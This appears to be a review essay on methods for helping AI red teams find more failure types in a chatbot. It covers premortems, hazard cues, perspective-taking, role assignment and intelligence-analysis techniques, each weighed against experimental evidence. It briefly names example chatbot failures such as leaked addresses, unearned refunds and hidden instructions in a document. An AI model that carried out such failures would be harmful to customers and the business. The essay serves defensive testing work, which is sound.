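Instructions such as "be less biased" and "look harder" don't specify what people should do differently. Researchers have had more success giving people a particular mental step. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Asking people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as they could. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later found that experts relied less on a starting number they were given if they first listed arguments against it.

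A tester could use the same step by writing down an assumption about what is safe ("the chatbot can't refund more than the price of the order") and then looking for reasons it might be false, which would give the search a definite target. But both papers measured how people weigh possibilities, not how many they discover, and testers can only apply the step to beliefs they think to write down.

Building sites provide better evidence about finding things. Workers there routinely overlook hazards, and safety researchers have tried giving them a list of energy sources to consider, such as gravity, electricity, chemicals and radiation. The theory is that every injury involves an unwanted release of energy. WorkSafe Saskatchewan's *Energy wheel* turns the list into a routine for meetings before a job. For each type of energy, workers ask whether it could be released there, what could happen if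 it is, and how they can control it.

Trials of these cues have found large gains:

- Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2013), in *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics*, studied six building crews, which identified 38% of hazards before the programme began. Hazard recognition then improved by 31%. The crews started at different times, which makes it less likely that some outside event caused the change, but they also got help with running their safety meetings.
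- CPWR's *Training* (2023), a bibliography from a US construction safety centre, summarises a trial in which crews used energy cues with a board for recording hazards. The share they identified rose from 54% to 77% at the planning stage.
- Tixier, Albert and Hallowell (2017), in *Proposing and Validating a New Way of Construction Hazard Recognition Training*, found that a lesson built around energy sources raised students' hazard recognition by 67.8%, while a standard safety lecture had no significant effect.

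These studies measured something close to coverage, because the researchers compared what people found with a reference list of hazards. The cues are much more specific than a blind-spot prompt and, like category lists, they supply content. Their success is good evidence that a well-chosen list of places to look can help, but little evidence about whether a bare warning does.

The gains were also uneven across types of hazard. CPWR summarises an analysis of three such programmes, covering 103 workers. Workers recognised temperature, chemical, radiation and biological hazards least at the start and still did at the end, although the total number of hazards they recognised had risen. In another study in the bibliography, workers found 57% of hazards in the four categories that cause most deaths and receive most of the attention in US training, but only 18% of all others. Some of those other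 hazards may be harder to see, but the gap is also what one would expect if training on a short list had taught people to look mainly for what was on it.

### Remembering a failure and discovering one

Unlike the internship students, red teamers can't find everything they need in their own memories. One of the building-site studies gives a rough idea of how much a better search helps when people lack relevant knowledge.

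In *Developing hazard recognition skill among the next-generation of construction professionals* (Albert, Jeelani and Han, 2020), 45 graduate students looked for hazards in photographs of real building sites. They then learned the energy cues, saw which hazards they had missed, studied common mistakes in visual search and chose reasons for each miss from a list of 13. Afterwards, they found 59% of the hazards in a new set of photographs, up from 38%. The study had no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the gain.

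The reasons students gave for missing hazards are more informative than the total. They blamed stopping too early 360 times before the training and 47 times afterwards, a fall of 87%. They blamed unfamiliarity with tools and equipment 121 times before and 101 times afterwards, a fall of 17%. Both falls are probably exaggerated, because students ticked fewer reasons for each missed hazard the second time, but that doesn't easily explain why one fall was so much larger than the other. Unfamiliarity with tools or tasks rose from about 11% of all the reasons to 23%. Once students searched more thoroughly, lack of knowledge accounted for a larger share of what they still missed.

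This suggests that a warning will help the shop's testers most early on, when they stop with many ideas still untried, and less once most of what they miss is unfamiliar to them.

Remembering and discovering overlap, however, because people can often work out a new possibility from things they already know. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, asked people to come up with options for important personal decisions, which takes some invention. Participants thought of fewer than half of their options unaided. When they used their own objectives as cues, they came up with more and better options. A red team could use the things a system is supposed to protect as cues. The shop's testers might ask how the chatbot could break each of the rules "only the customer can see the order" and "refunds go only to people who deserve them". This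 gives them a direction without an example to fixate on, although nobody in these studies tried it on an AI system.

Testers can also be wrong in a way the internship students couldn't. A student who says a short commute matters to them is right, but a tester who suggests that the chatbot might reveal a stranger's order is guessing until someone makes it happen. A warned team may therefore produce many more suspicions but a much smaller gain in confirmed failures. The internship warning was also based on earlier research showing that people leave out about half of their objectives. A manager has no such figure for a chatbot, and can honestly say only that the list is probably incomplete.

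Bond and colleagues looked at each student's list separately, so their results can't show whether the members of a warned team would together find more types of failure or would mostly add the same ones.

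## Does imagining that the failure has already happened reveal more risks?

In a premortem, people explain a failure as if it had already happened, rather than being warned that their list is incomplete. Companies and project teams usually run it as a group exercise before work begins. The technique is more popular than the evidence justifies. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, got 278,000 Google results for it but described just five studies as the bulk of the research since 2007.

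### How a premortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein made the method well known. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes these steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
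4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going around until they have recorded them all.
5. The project manager later reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein calls the mental step behind the exercise prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already occurred.

EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 guide from a group of contractors who run US Department of Energy sites, has the facilitator describe the disaster vividly: the project is late and far over budget, lawsuits are under way, and former teammates avoid eye contact on the street. Everyone then writes silently for up to 20 minutes. The facilitator moves on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. EFCOG also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project.

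If the furniture shop's manager asks only for the story of the disaster, a tester might write a good one about a data leak and stop there. Klein's instruction to list every possible reason for the failure is a better choice for a team that wants to find many different risks.

EFCOG recommends holding the premortem early, before people feel that naming a risk means criticising a colleague's work. Dickinson proposes a second one halfway through the project, when teams tend to be more open to changing how they work. A midpoint premortem could suit a red team whose testers have settled into habits. However, Dickinson's evidence is feedback from 14 executive MBA students, not a count of the risks they found.

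### Where the 30% figure comes from

The 30% improvement that supporters of the premortem often cite comes from research that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. According to *The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the evidence, people came up with about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons.

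Klein's article describes the same result as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". EFCOG cites Klein's article for an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. The original finding was about the number of reasons, not their accuracy or the ability to find risks.

The original result is equivalent to a red teamer listing more failures, but it doesn't show whether a premortem would add new types of failure to the list.

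### Less confidence in the plan

A premortem might make people less confident in a plan, give them more reasons to worry about it, or give them different reasons. The experiments that measured confidence found a fairly clear effect.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students evaluate a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or were in a control group. *The premortem* reports that imagining failure reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. After the students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. A red team's doubts may likewise fade once it has suggested fixes, whether or not the fixes work.

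*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott) tested whether imagining any outcome, good or bad, lowers confidence in a plan. Fifty-three students judged a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by requiring everyone to change their email password within five days. One group imagined that the plan had completely failed, another that it had completely succeeded, and a third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the group that imagined failure, and only that group differed reliably from the one that did the unrelated task. Being certain about the outcome was apparently not enough to lower confidence, since the students who imagined success were certain too.

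Lower confidence could be useful in red teaming, since testers who run out of ideas may become too sure that a chatbot is safe. Explaining an imagined disaster might counteract this. But a tester can lose confidence without finding anything new, and neither experiment shows whether the extra doubt about the plans was justified. Keysor and colleagues conclude that their procedure improved idea generation, although the results they report are about students' confidence in the plan and understanding of it.

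### More risks, and better ones

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) ran the experiment most relevant to a red-teaming manager. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to upgrade a torpedo that exploded only on contact by adding a fuse that could detect a nearby target.

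In *The premortem*, a panel of senior faculty members scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced them. A risk had to score above 70 on both to count as a quality risk. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding "black swans", unlikely but potentially catastrophic events. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed such risks, so the panel could check whether teams found risks that experts had overlooked.

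This experiment meets several conditions for a fair test. Both groups had the same amount of time, and the panel checked that the risks were plausible. But 101 people in teams of that size make at most 25 teams, which is few for comparing two methods. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the research, reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests, so it may not have been better on everything the researchers measured. The quality risks were also counted team by team, which doesn't show how many different ones the premortem teams found in total.

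Auditors have had similar results. Dickinson summarises an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) in which 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms looked for ways that fraud could occur. Those who did a premortem identified more fraud risks, and better ones, than those who brainstormed. Looking for fraud is closer to red teaming than most planning tasks, because auditors have to imagine how someone might get around the rules.

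*Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment in which 48 officer cadets used a shorter version of the premortem. Small teams completed six field challenges, using the premortem for half and their usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, they planned better, got stuck on one approach less often, made fewer errors and took no longer overall. However, the experiment did not measure how many types of failure they foresaw.

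### Different risks

Brainstorming is fairly easy to beat. Comparing the premortem with another exercise that makes people think about failure is a harder test. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared it with a method in which people evaluate a plan by considering a worst-case scenario.

In one experiment, 72 members of university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. A premortem, in which people imagine that the plan has already failed, produced about as many solutions and reasons for failure as the comparison method. In a later experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan, either alone or in groups, and the premortem produced more reasons for failure. The plan's unfamiliarity may explain the different result, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

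Both times, the two methods produced a different spread of reasons across categories. This suggests that each method drew people's attention to different parts of the plan, even when it didn't give them a longer list. A manager could have half the testers use each method, which might reduce the overlap between their lists.

A premortem can change the spread of ideas without widening it. Suppose testers using the worst-case method have five ideas about privacy and five about refunds, while testers doing a premortem have nine about privacy and one about refunds. Both groups have ten ideas, but the premortem has narrowed the search.

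Bettin, Steelman and colleagues give an example from software design in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*. A six-person team ran two premortems on a device it was designing for libraries to lend to people with little computer experience, so that they could video-call a tutor. The team listed 17 possible failures in the premortem about using the device and 13 in the one about borrowing and returning it. Some were technical, such as a dropped connection. Others involved people, such as a librarian who makes the device sound difficult or a borrower who damages it in a way that is hard to detect.

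The team proposed 33 solutions, 15 of which were new to everyone on it. The team didn't report a similar count for the failures, and nobody ran a comparison session, so it is unclear how many of the 30 failures would have come up in an ordinary meeting. When someone read out a failure, everyone who had written down the same one raised a hand. This step would be useful to any red team, because a manager who recorded the raised hands would know how much the testers' lists overlapped.

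### Thirty-nine premortems at a nuclear site

The largest set of field data comes from Savannah River, a US nuclear site in South Carolina. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems held there over almost eight years. Each took about three hours and identified between 11 and 60 risks, for a total of 1,232.

Projects at the site later compiled official lists of their risks, called risk registers. Of the 425 risks on these registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems. The other 112 came from later reviews, in which staff went through activities such as design, construction and testing one at a time, using guide lists and risk topics.

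The 74% is the premortems' share of the 425 risks that somebody found, so it may overstate their share of all the risks. If another 100 were still undiscovered, the premortems would have found 313 out of 525, or 60%. We can't use the later reviews to estimate how many remained, because staff started with the premortem's list and looked for additions. They weren't searching independently, so their results don't show how often a fresh search would turn up the same risks.

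The premortems were also run first, before the obvious risks had been identified. Another method might have found 74% or more if it had gone first, and there was no comparison group of projects to test this. These numbers are therefore not enough to support EFCOG's conclusion that premortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques.

EFCOG expects a premortem to catch most of the significant risks, but the reviews held after the premortems found a similar mix of major, moderate and low risks. EFCOG suggests that teams may have known more about their projects by then, or that the guide lists may have focused their attention. Bettin and colleagues also warn that a premortem doesn't guarantee that a team finds every risk, and they suggest combining it with existing lists of risk types. If the shop's testers combine the two, they should probably finish the premortem before seeing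 the list.

In the Savannah River data, premortems also turned up smaller problems, which eases the worry that imagining a disaster might make people ignore them. Across 19 projects, 40% of the risks from premortems later got a low rating and 41% a moderate one.

### Which part of the exercise does the work?

A premortem combines certainty about the outcome, attention to failure, permission to criticise and time to write alone. Most experiments test these together, so a manager who wants to shorten the exercise has little guidance about what to keep.

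The 1989 research gives some support to the idea that certainty helps, because people gave more reasons for an event that had definitely happened. The experiments comparing the premortem with the worst-case method, which also directs attention to failure, give weaker support. The premortem produced a longer list in only one of the two comparisons.

**Permission to criticise** is central to Klein's own explanation. He describes a project to give military air-campaign planners new algorithms. One team member had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, but in the premortem he pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. People in the room already knew about both the problem and the solution, so nobody needed a better imagination. A premortem could similarly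 help a red team whose testers hesitate to criticise a feature their manager likes.

This can't be the whole explanation. Students judging a university's password policy presumably had little reason to be polite, and the premortem still lowered their confidence. In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no reliable difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and people who did it in a group. The experiment was small, but it found no evidence that the effect depends on having colleagues present.

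**Writing ideas down individually** could account for some of the premortem's advantage over brainstorming. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis showing that people produce fewer unique ideas when they brainstorm in a group than when they brainstorm individually. EFCOG similarly reports from experience that the most talkative people tend to dominate an ordinary brainstorming session and the others follow them. If members of the premortem teams in the torpedo experiment each wrote a list first, as Klein recommends, the teams might have done better even without imagining a failure.

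A fairly simple experiment could tell these explanations apart. Every tester would write alone for the same amount of time. Half would read that the chatbot has already caused a disaster and explain why, and the other half would list ways it could cause one. If both halves found the same number of failure types, the shop could skip the imagined disaster and keep the time for writing alone.

### Premortems for AI models

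An AI model working alone can't be swayed by talkative colleagues, so if a premortem helps it, the benefit probably comes from thinking about failure or treating failure as certain. Researchers have recently tried several prompts of this kind, mostly to improve a model's answers or plans rather than to find weaknesses in another system.

In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models list possible harms, analyse their consequences and set constraints before answering a request. They tested this premortem-style prompt on 2,652 harmful requests related to finance, law and medicine, and AI judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. For one version of Google's Gemma model, the average was 3.15 with no special prompt, 2.82 with an ordinary safety instruction and 2.38 with the premortem-style prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 3.23, so the improvement didn't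 come just from having the model write more before it answered.

*SIMMER* (2026) tests a related prompt called counterfactual foresight, which takes a model through structured checks for possible failures before it writes a plan. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.48 fewer failures per plan across 100 tasks, including 0.58 fewer latent failures, which don't show up immediately. The checks specify what the model should consider, so the prompt is partly a list of categories.

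In both cases, the models avoided more failures, but they didn't necessarily discover more types of failure. A model could make its answers much safer by thinking of one obvious harm each time. The training examples that Kim and colleagues prepared listed an average of only 2.4 harms per request.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) lists a premortem among the prompts that made models' forecasts more accurate, but only in the simpler tests, before the researchers adjusted for the number of prompts compared. The paper also measures the accuracy of the final forecast, which could improve without the model thinking of anything new.

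In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring what a model overlooks. They asked models to predict the cruxes of a forecast, meaning the factual questions that could change its conclusion and on which separate attempts at the forecast would disagree. They used 11 prompts, one of them a premortem, for 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They then compared the predictions with the cruxes that emerged when a model made each forecast many times.

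The researchers mixed the predicted and actual cruxes together and grouped those about the same thing. About 40% of the groups contained both kinds, compared with the 71% or so expected if the labels "predicted" and "actual" were shuffled at random. The two sets of cruxes therefore had less in common than two random samples from the same pool would. For example, on the question of whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model predicted that the forecasts would depend on whether the airline had enough cash. The actual forecasts also differed on how much another budget airline's bankruptcy mattered.

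The model making the Metaculus predictions hadn't seen the web searches behind the forecasts, which could explain some of the mismatch. But Reber and colleagues found a similar gap for 59 college basketball games, where the model had read all the same reports. Asking the model to be more specific in the basketball test didn't increase the overlap. The basketball predictions used other prompts, and the main Metaculus result combines all 11 prompts, so neither shows how well the premortem worked by itself.

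The predicted cruxes were generally sensible questions, and some may have mattered to the outcome. A red team could ask an AI model to imagine how a chatbot will fail, get an equally sensible list, and still have to run the chatbot many times to find out how it actually fails.

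## Does taking another person's point of view lead people to different problems?

Asking red teamers to take another person's point of view could help in two ways. A tester told to think like a swindler might become better at predicting what swindlers do. Or the tester might predict swindlers badly but still try things nobody on the team would otherwise have tried.

Imagining another person's point of view may help red teamers find problems even if they guess wrong about that person, because they can check whether an attack works. Suppose a tester imagines that a swindler would pretend to be a courier. Real swindlers may never do this, but if a furniture shop's chatbot gives the "courier" a customer's address, the team has found a privacy failure. Psychologists have tested whether perspective-taking helps people judge others accurately, while software engineers have tested whether assigned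 points of view help teams find more errors.

### Guessing what another person thinks

Most people expect perspective-taking to make them more accurate. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described some of their experiments to 336 online workers. About 68% predicted that people told to take another person's perspective would do better than people who weren't.

The researchers ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, they compared the two conditions in 1,103 people, who judged strangers by naming the emotion in a face, telling real smiles from fake ones or spotting lies. In the next nine, 825 people predicted the preferences, opinions or impressions of a romantic partner or someone they had just met. Across all 25, the instruction made people slightly less accurate, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Results varied, and in one smile experiment the instruction made people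 more accurate. It is safer to conclude that the instruction doesn't reliably help than that it does harm.

The last experiment also tested an alternative, asking the other person directly. In 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements about tastes and opinions. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked, some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, and others spent those five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

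| Preparation | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number people thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asking about all 20 statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Other couples could discuss only half of the statements, and their accuracy improved only on that half. People who asked their partner were not much more confident than people who imagined their partner's point of view, so they seem not to have noticed how much asking had helped. If the shop's team wants to know whether a bereaved customer would find a reply cruel, it should ask bereaved customers.

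Eyal and colleagues did find that the instruction changed how people thought. Four of the experiments included a puzzle about a girl called Vicki, whose sister moves Vicki's violin while Vicki is outside. People told to take Vicki's perspective were less likely to expect her to look in the new place, which they knew about but she didn't. In the first 15 experiments, people who got the instruction also took longer to answer. The instruction moved people away from their own point of view, but on most of the tests it didn't make them more accurate about anyone else's.

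These experiments also differ from red teaming. Eyal and colleagues point out that people in the comparison groups were already guessing about another person, because that was the task. The instruction might do more for people who wouldn't otherwise consider anyone else, such as a politician who proposes a policy without thinking about what citizens want. A red teamer is more like the politician, because someone told to "find failures in this chatbot" may never think about a customer cancelling a dead parent's order. A reminder that such customers exist could be useful even if the tester misjudges how they feel.

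### Thinking about a role and acting it out

Negotiators and military planners are often told to imagine how the other side sees a conflict. Intelligence analysts have a set procedure for this called Red Hat analysis. Green and Armstrong (2011) tested the advice in *Role Thinking*, using nine conflicts whose outcomes they already knew. They asked people to think about how each side would view the situation and then predict its decision.

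The predictions were hardly better than guesses, which would have been right 28% of the time. Twenty-seven naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, made 101 predictions and got 31% right. Another 103 students, in their second year of a course on organisational behaviour, made 107 predictions and got 33% right. But when groups of novices took on the roles and interacted with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

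Earlier research gave similar results. In tests described in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, 352 students role-played five conflicts and correctly predicted 61% of the decisions. Similar participants who made predictions without any help got 27% right, and 21 game theorists got 28%.

Role players probably do better because they respond to each other, so they learn things that nobody had to imagine beforehand. Red teamers can get some of the same benefit by playing their roles against the chatbot. A tester who plays a swindler for a whole conversation sees each reply and can build on it, while one who only lists what a swindler might do has to guess how the chatbot would react. This is a reason to give testers time to act out their roles, but the conflict experiments measured whether people predicted decisions correctly, not how many different possibilities they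 thought of.

### A team can gain when none of its members do

Assigned roles could widen a team's search without making anyone better at searching. Suppose three of the shop's testers, Asha, Ben and Chloe, each find four types of failure in two separate versions of an exercise. In the first, they work without roles. In the second, Asha plays a swindler, Ben a customer who writes in Turkish, and Chloe a woman cancelling her dead father's order.

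| Tester | Failure types found without roles | Failure types found with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | Refund without proof, leaked address, invented warranty, rude reply | Refund without proof, leaked address, double refund, hidden instructions in a document |
| Ben | Refund without proof, leaked address, invented warranty, dangerous cleaning advice | Misread Turkish, wrong delivery date, invented warranty, dangerous cleaning advice |
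| Chloe | Refund without proof, leaked address, rude reply, double refund | Leaked address, rude reply, refusal of a valid cancellation, invented warranty |

The testers' lists have 12 entries in total both times. Without roles, six entries repeat a colleague's finding, so the team has found six types of failure. With roles, two entries are repeats, so the team has found ten. If the chatbot has 20 types of failure in all, the team's coverage rises from 30% to 50%, although each tester's own coverage stays at 20%. A study that compared only individual averages would not detect this gain.

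Reducing overlap can also make testers more likely to miss a particular failure. Without roles, all three testers looked for undeserved refunds, but with roles only Asha did. If each tester who looks for a failure has an independent 50% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of three finds it is 87.5%, compared with 50% for Asha alone. Roles are therefore most useful when testers would otherwise keep finding the same easy failures.

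The roles also have to lead people to different parts of the system. If the manager asked all three testers to play swindlers, their lists might overlap even more than before.

### Reading as a user, a designer or a tester

Software engineers have tried this idea on requirements documents, which are written before a program and describe what it should do. Companies have inspectors check these documents for errors, such as missing or contradictory rules. In perspective-based reading, each inspector reads the document from the point of view of someone who will depend on it.

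Inspectors do some of the work of the person whose point of view they take. The one reading as a tester designs tests for the program, the one reading as a designer draws up a high-level design, and the one reading as a user writes a user's manual. They answer a set of questions as they work. The tester, for example, asks whether a similar test for another requirement would give a contradictory result.

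Basili, Green and colleagues (1996), in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tried the method with professional developers at NASA, 12 in a pilot in November 1994 and 14 in a second run in June 1995. The developers first read two documents in their usual way. Two days later, they each learned one perspective and used it to read two more. Two of the four documents described everyday systems, a cash machine and a parking garage, and contained 29 and 27 planted errors. The other two described NASA flight software and contained 15 each.

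The developers worked alone, and the researchers then combined their lists into every possible team of three and counted the errors that at least one member had found. Each perspective-based team had one user, one designer and one tester. The researchers could calculate coverage directly because they had a list of the errors.

| Run and documents | One reader, usual method | One reader, perspective | Team of three, usual method | Team of three, perspectives |
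|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, everyday | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| 1994, NASA | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| 1995, everyday | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| 1995, NASA | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

In 1995, the teams' gains were statistically significant for both kinds of document, but individuals improved significantly only on the everyday ones. In the pilot, neither individuals nor teams improved significantly at the usual 5% level, though the teams came close on the everyday documents. The developers had said the NASA documents were too long, so the researchers shortened them for the second run. They also added training and moved everyone from their own desks to a classroom.

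Everyone used their usual method first and perspective-based reading second, and no comparison group used the usual method on both days, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. But some of the more experienced developers drifted back to their old habits when they were supposed to be using perspective-based reading, which could have hidden part of the benefit.

### Did the readers overlap less?

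In the 1995 results for the NASA documents, the average individual score and the average team score each rose by about 8% of its original value. These similar gains suggest that the results differ from the example with Asha, Ben and Chloe, even though only the team gain was statistically significant.

The table also gives a rough estimate of the overlap, which was about the same with either method. On the everyday documents in 1995, developers using their usual method each found 24.6% of the errors. Three of them would have covered 73.9% without overlap but actually covered 48.2%, so about 35% of their findings were repeats. With perspectives, three developers would have covered 96.4% without overlap but actually covered 62.4%, so about 35% were again repeats. On the NASA documents, about 44% of findings were repeats with either method.

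Assigned perspectives may still have made readers a little more likely to find different errors. People who each find more errors will usually overlap more by chance. If all the errors were equally easy to find and people searched independently, repeats on the everyday documents would have risen from about 23% to 29%, but they stayed level. Even so, much of the teams' gain seems to have come from each person reading better, rather than from three people looking in different places.

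Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, tested the overlap more directly. They had 30 fourth-year students at Lund University in Sweden read either the cash machine document or the parking garage document, with ten assigned to each perspective. The perspectives did not differ significantly in how many errors students found, how many they found per hour, or which errors they found. In each document, students found 24 different errors, including ten that readers from all three perspectives found.

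That last comparison depends heavily on the size of the groups, because a perspective counts as having found an error if even one of its students found it. A better check is to form hypothetical teams from the researchers' published list of which student found which error. In this experiment, mixing the perspectives made almost no difference to how many errors such teams would find. For the parking garage, teams with one reader from each perspective and teams of three readers with the same perspective would both find an average of 14.3 of the 30 errors. The cash machine list lacks one student's findings, but without that student, mixed teams would average 15.4 of the 29 errors and the others 15.0.

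Small differences could still exist. In simulated experiments of the same size, the researchers' statistical test worked reliably when a perspective raised the chance of finding certain errors by more than 30 percentage points, or more than 20 when errors were hard to find. Increases of that size would be large, since the average student found only about 25% of the errors, though Regnell and colleagues call them relatively small. The students also had very little industrial experience, and a professional designer might notice things that a student playing a designer would not.

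Regnell and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment at Kaiserslautern in Germany, with two runs of 25 and 26 participants. Simulated teams found significantly more errors with perspective-based reading than without a set method. However, readers using different perspectives did not differ significantly in how well they caught any of five classes of error. This fits the idea that the procedure made people read more carefully without making them specialists.

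### Is it the role or the instructions that come with it?

Researchers have disagreed about how well these methods work. Regnell and colleagues review nine earlier experiments. Five tested a related method, defect-based reading, in which each inspector looks for particular kinds of error instead of taking a role. Two of these found a clear benefit, two found none and one had mixed results. Three other experiments compared perspective-based reading with ordinary reading, and all three found some benefit. The remaining one compared two versions of perspective-based reading.

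The largest of those three, with 66 participants, also found that perspective-based readers were less productive, even though they detected more errors. They may have detected more partly because they spent longer.

Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments on teams and found no clear overall benefit. On requirements documents, teams using perspectives did better than teams with no set method but worse than teams using checklists. The experiments also showed strong signs of researcher bias, which make the favourable results harder to trust.

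The comparison with checklists is especially important because perspective-based reading combines a role with a practical task and a set of questions. When it beats reading without any method, the task or the questions could be responsible rather than the role. If a checklist does better than perspective-based reading, the role may add less than good instructions about what to look for.

A manager who tells someone to "think like a customer" therefore gives them only a small part of what the NASA developers received. It would be closer to have one tester write a help page for customers and try every step of it on the chatbot, while another writes test cases for each of the shop's refund rules. These tasks would lead the testers to examine different parts of the system even if neither was good at imagining how someone else thinks.

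### Attackers as personas

Computer security has a more direct equivalent of the swindler role. Security engineers use threat modelling to work out how someone could attack a system, ideally before it is built. In a method called Persona non Grata, they describe a typical unwanted user, including the person's goals and skills, then work out what that person might do.

Mead, Shull and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Thread Modeling Method*, describe a comparison of this method with two others in the US government's 2016 financial year. One was STRIDE, in which people draw a model of the system and its data flows and look for six kinds of threat, such as tampering and information disclosure. The other was Security Cards, which encourages people to brainstorm instead of following a checklist. The two scenarios were an aircraft maintenance system and a swarm of drones. According to a copy of their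 account on a page titled *Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool 2016 Tutorial*, three universities agreed to teach the methods to more than 250 people of varying experience.

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers worked, describes Persona non Grata as consistent but says it finds only a subset of threat types. Consistency is less useful to a red team that is adding people to widen its search than to a company that wants similar results whoever does the work. If everyone who imagines the same attacker finds the same threats, a second group will mostly repeat the first group's findings.

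The method may also miss some problems because it concentrates on attackers, and adding ordinary users to the personas could help it find some of them.

But the Lund students also had different roles, and they still found much the same errors. A manager who assigns personas, or asks testers to write their own as some AI red teamers have done, should record which tester finds which failure. The manager can then use those records to compare possible teams, as with the parking garage errors. If testers with different personas find as many of the same failures as testers who share one, it would make more sense to give them different tasks or different parts of the system to test.

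## What have intelligence agencies learned from techniques that challenge analysts?

Like red teamers, intelligence analysts can overlook a possibility that a newcomer would raise. They judge what other governments are doing from incomplete evidence, often after years on the same subject. Agencies have tried to prevent such oversights with structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for exposing assumptions and considering alternatives. Some of these techniques are decades old, but agencies have rarely tested whether they work.

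### Why agencies wanted built-in disagreement

On 4 October 1973, US intelligence agencies jointly reported that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours remained unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked two days later. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how William Colby, who had become head of US intelligence a month before the war, accepted that the main problem was poor interpretation, not a lack of facts. He wanted an "automatic challenge" to the consensus.

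His staff spent most of 1974 on a proposal and interviewed senior managers, most of whom opposed a permanent devil's advocate. Some said everyone would know the advocate was playing a role, which would push that person towards extreme positions. One asked what policymakers could do with an objection the agencies had no reason to think correct.

Richard Shryock, who ran the unit that wrote the proposal, had a more modest purpose. He wanted a challenger to remind analysts that they might have "overlooked or unconsciously suppressed something important", and thought the challenger would need a fresh perspective more than deep knowledge. Such a reminder is close to a blind-spot prompt, except that it comes from someone who doesn't share the analysts' preconceptions. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

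Interest in these techniques grew again after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Two days after the attacks, the head of the CIA ordered the agency to create a "red cell" to think unconventionally. In 2004, Congress made alternative analysis one of the duties of the new Director of National Intelligence. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) say the techniques became popular partly because they address known errors in thinking, such as settling on the first plausible explanation. Their report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, was written for the research organisation RAND.

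### Five ways to challenge a judgement

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) explains many of these techniques to analysts. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) is for both civilian and military teams. It uses "red teaming" more broadly than AI companies do, to mean challenging an organisation's own plans and assumptions.

In a **key assumptions check**, analysts write down what has to be true for their conclusion to hold, then question each item. In one CIA paper that Artner and colleagues reviewed, analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each assumption, they weighed the evidence on both sides, noted gaps in their information, considered what would follow if it were false, and asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. The furniture shop's testers might discover that they have all assumed customers only type. If the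 chatbot also accepts photographs, nobody has tested that part of it.

In **devil's advocacy**, someone argues against the main conclusion whether or not they doubt it. The advocate sets out the conclusion and its supporting evidence, picks the assumptions that seem easiest to challenge, and looks for doubtful information, possible deception and gaps. The CIA recommends this when there is a strong consensus on a question too important to get wrong.

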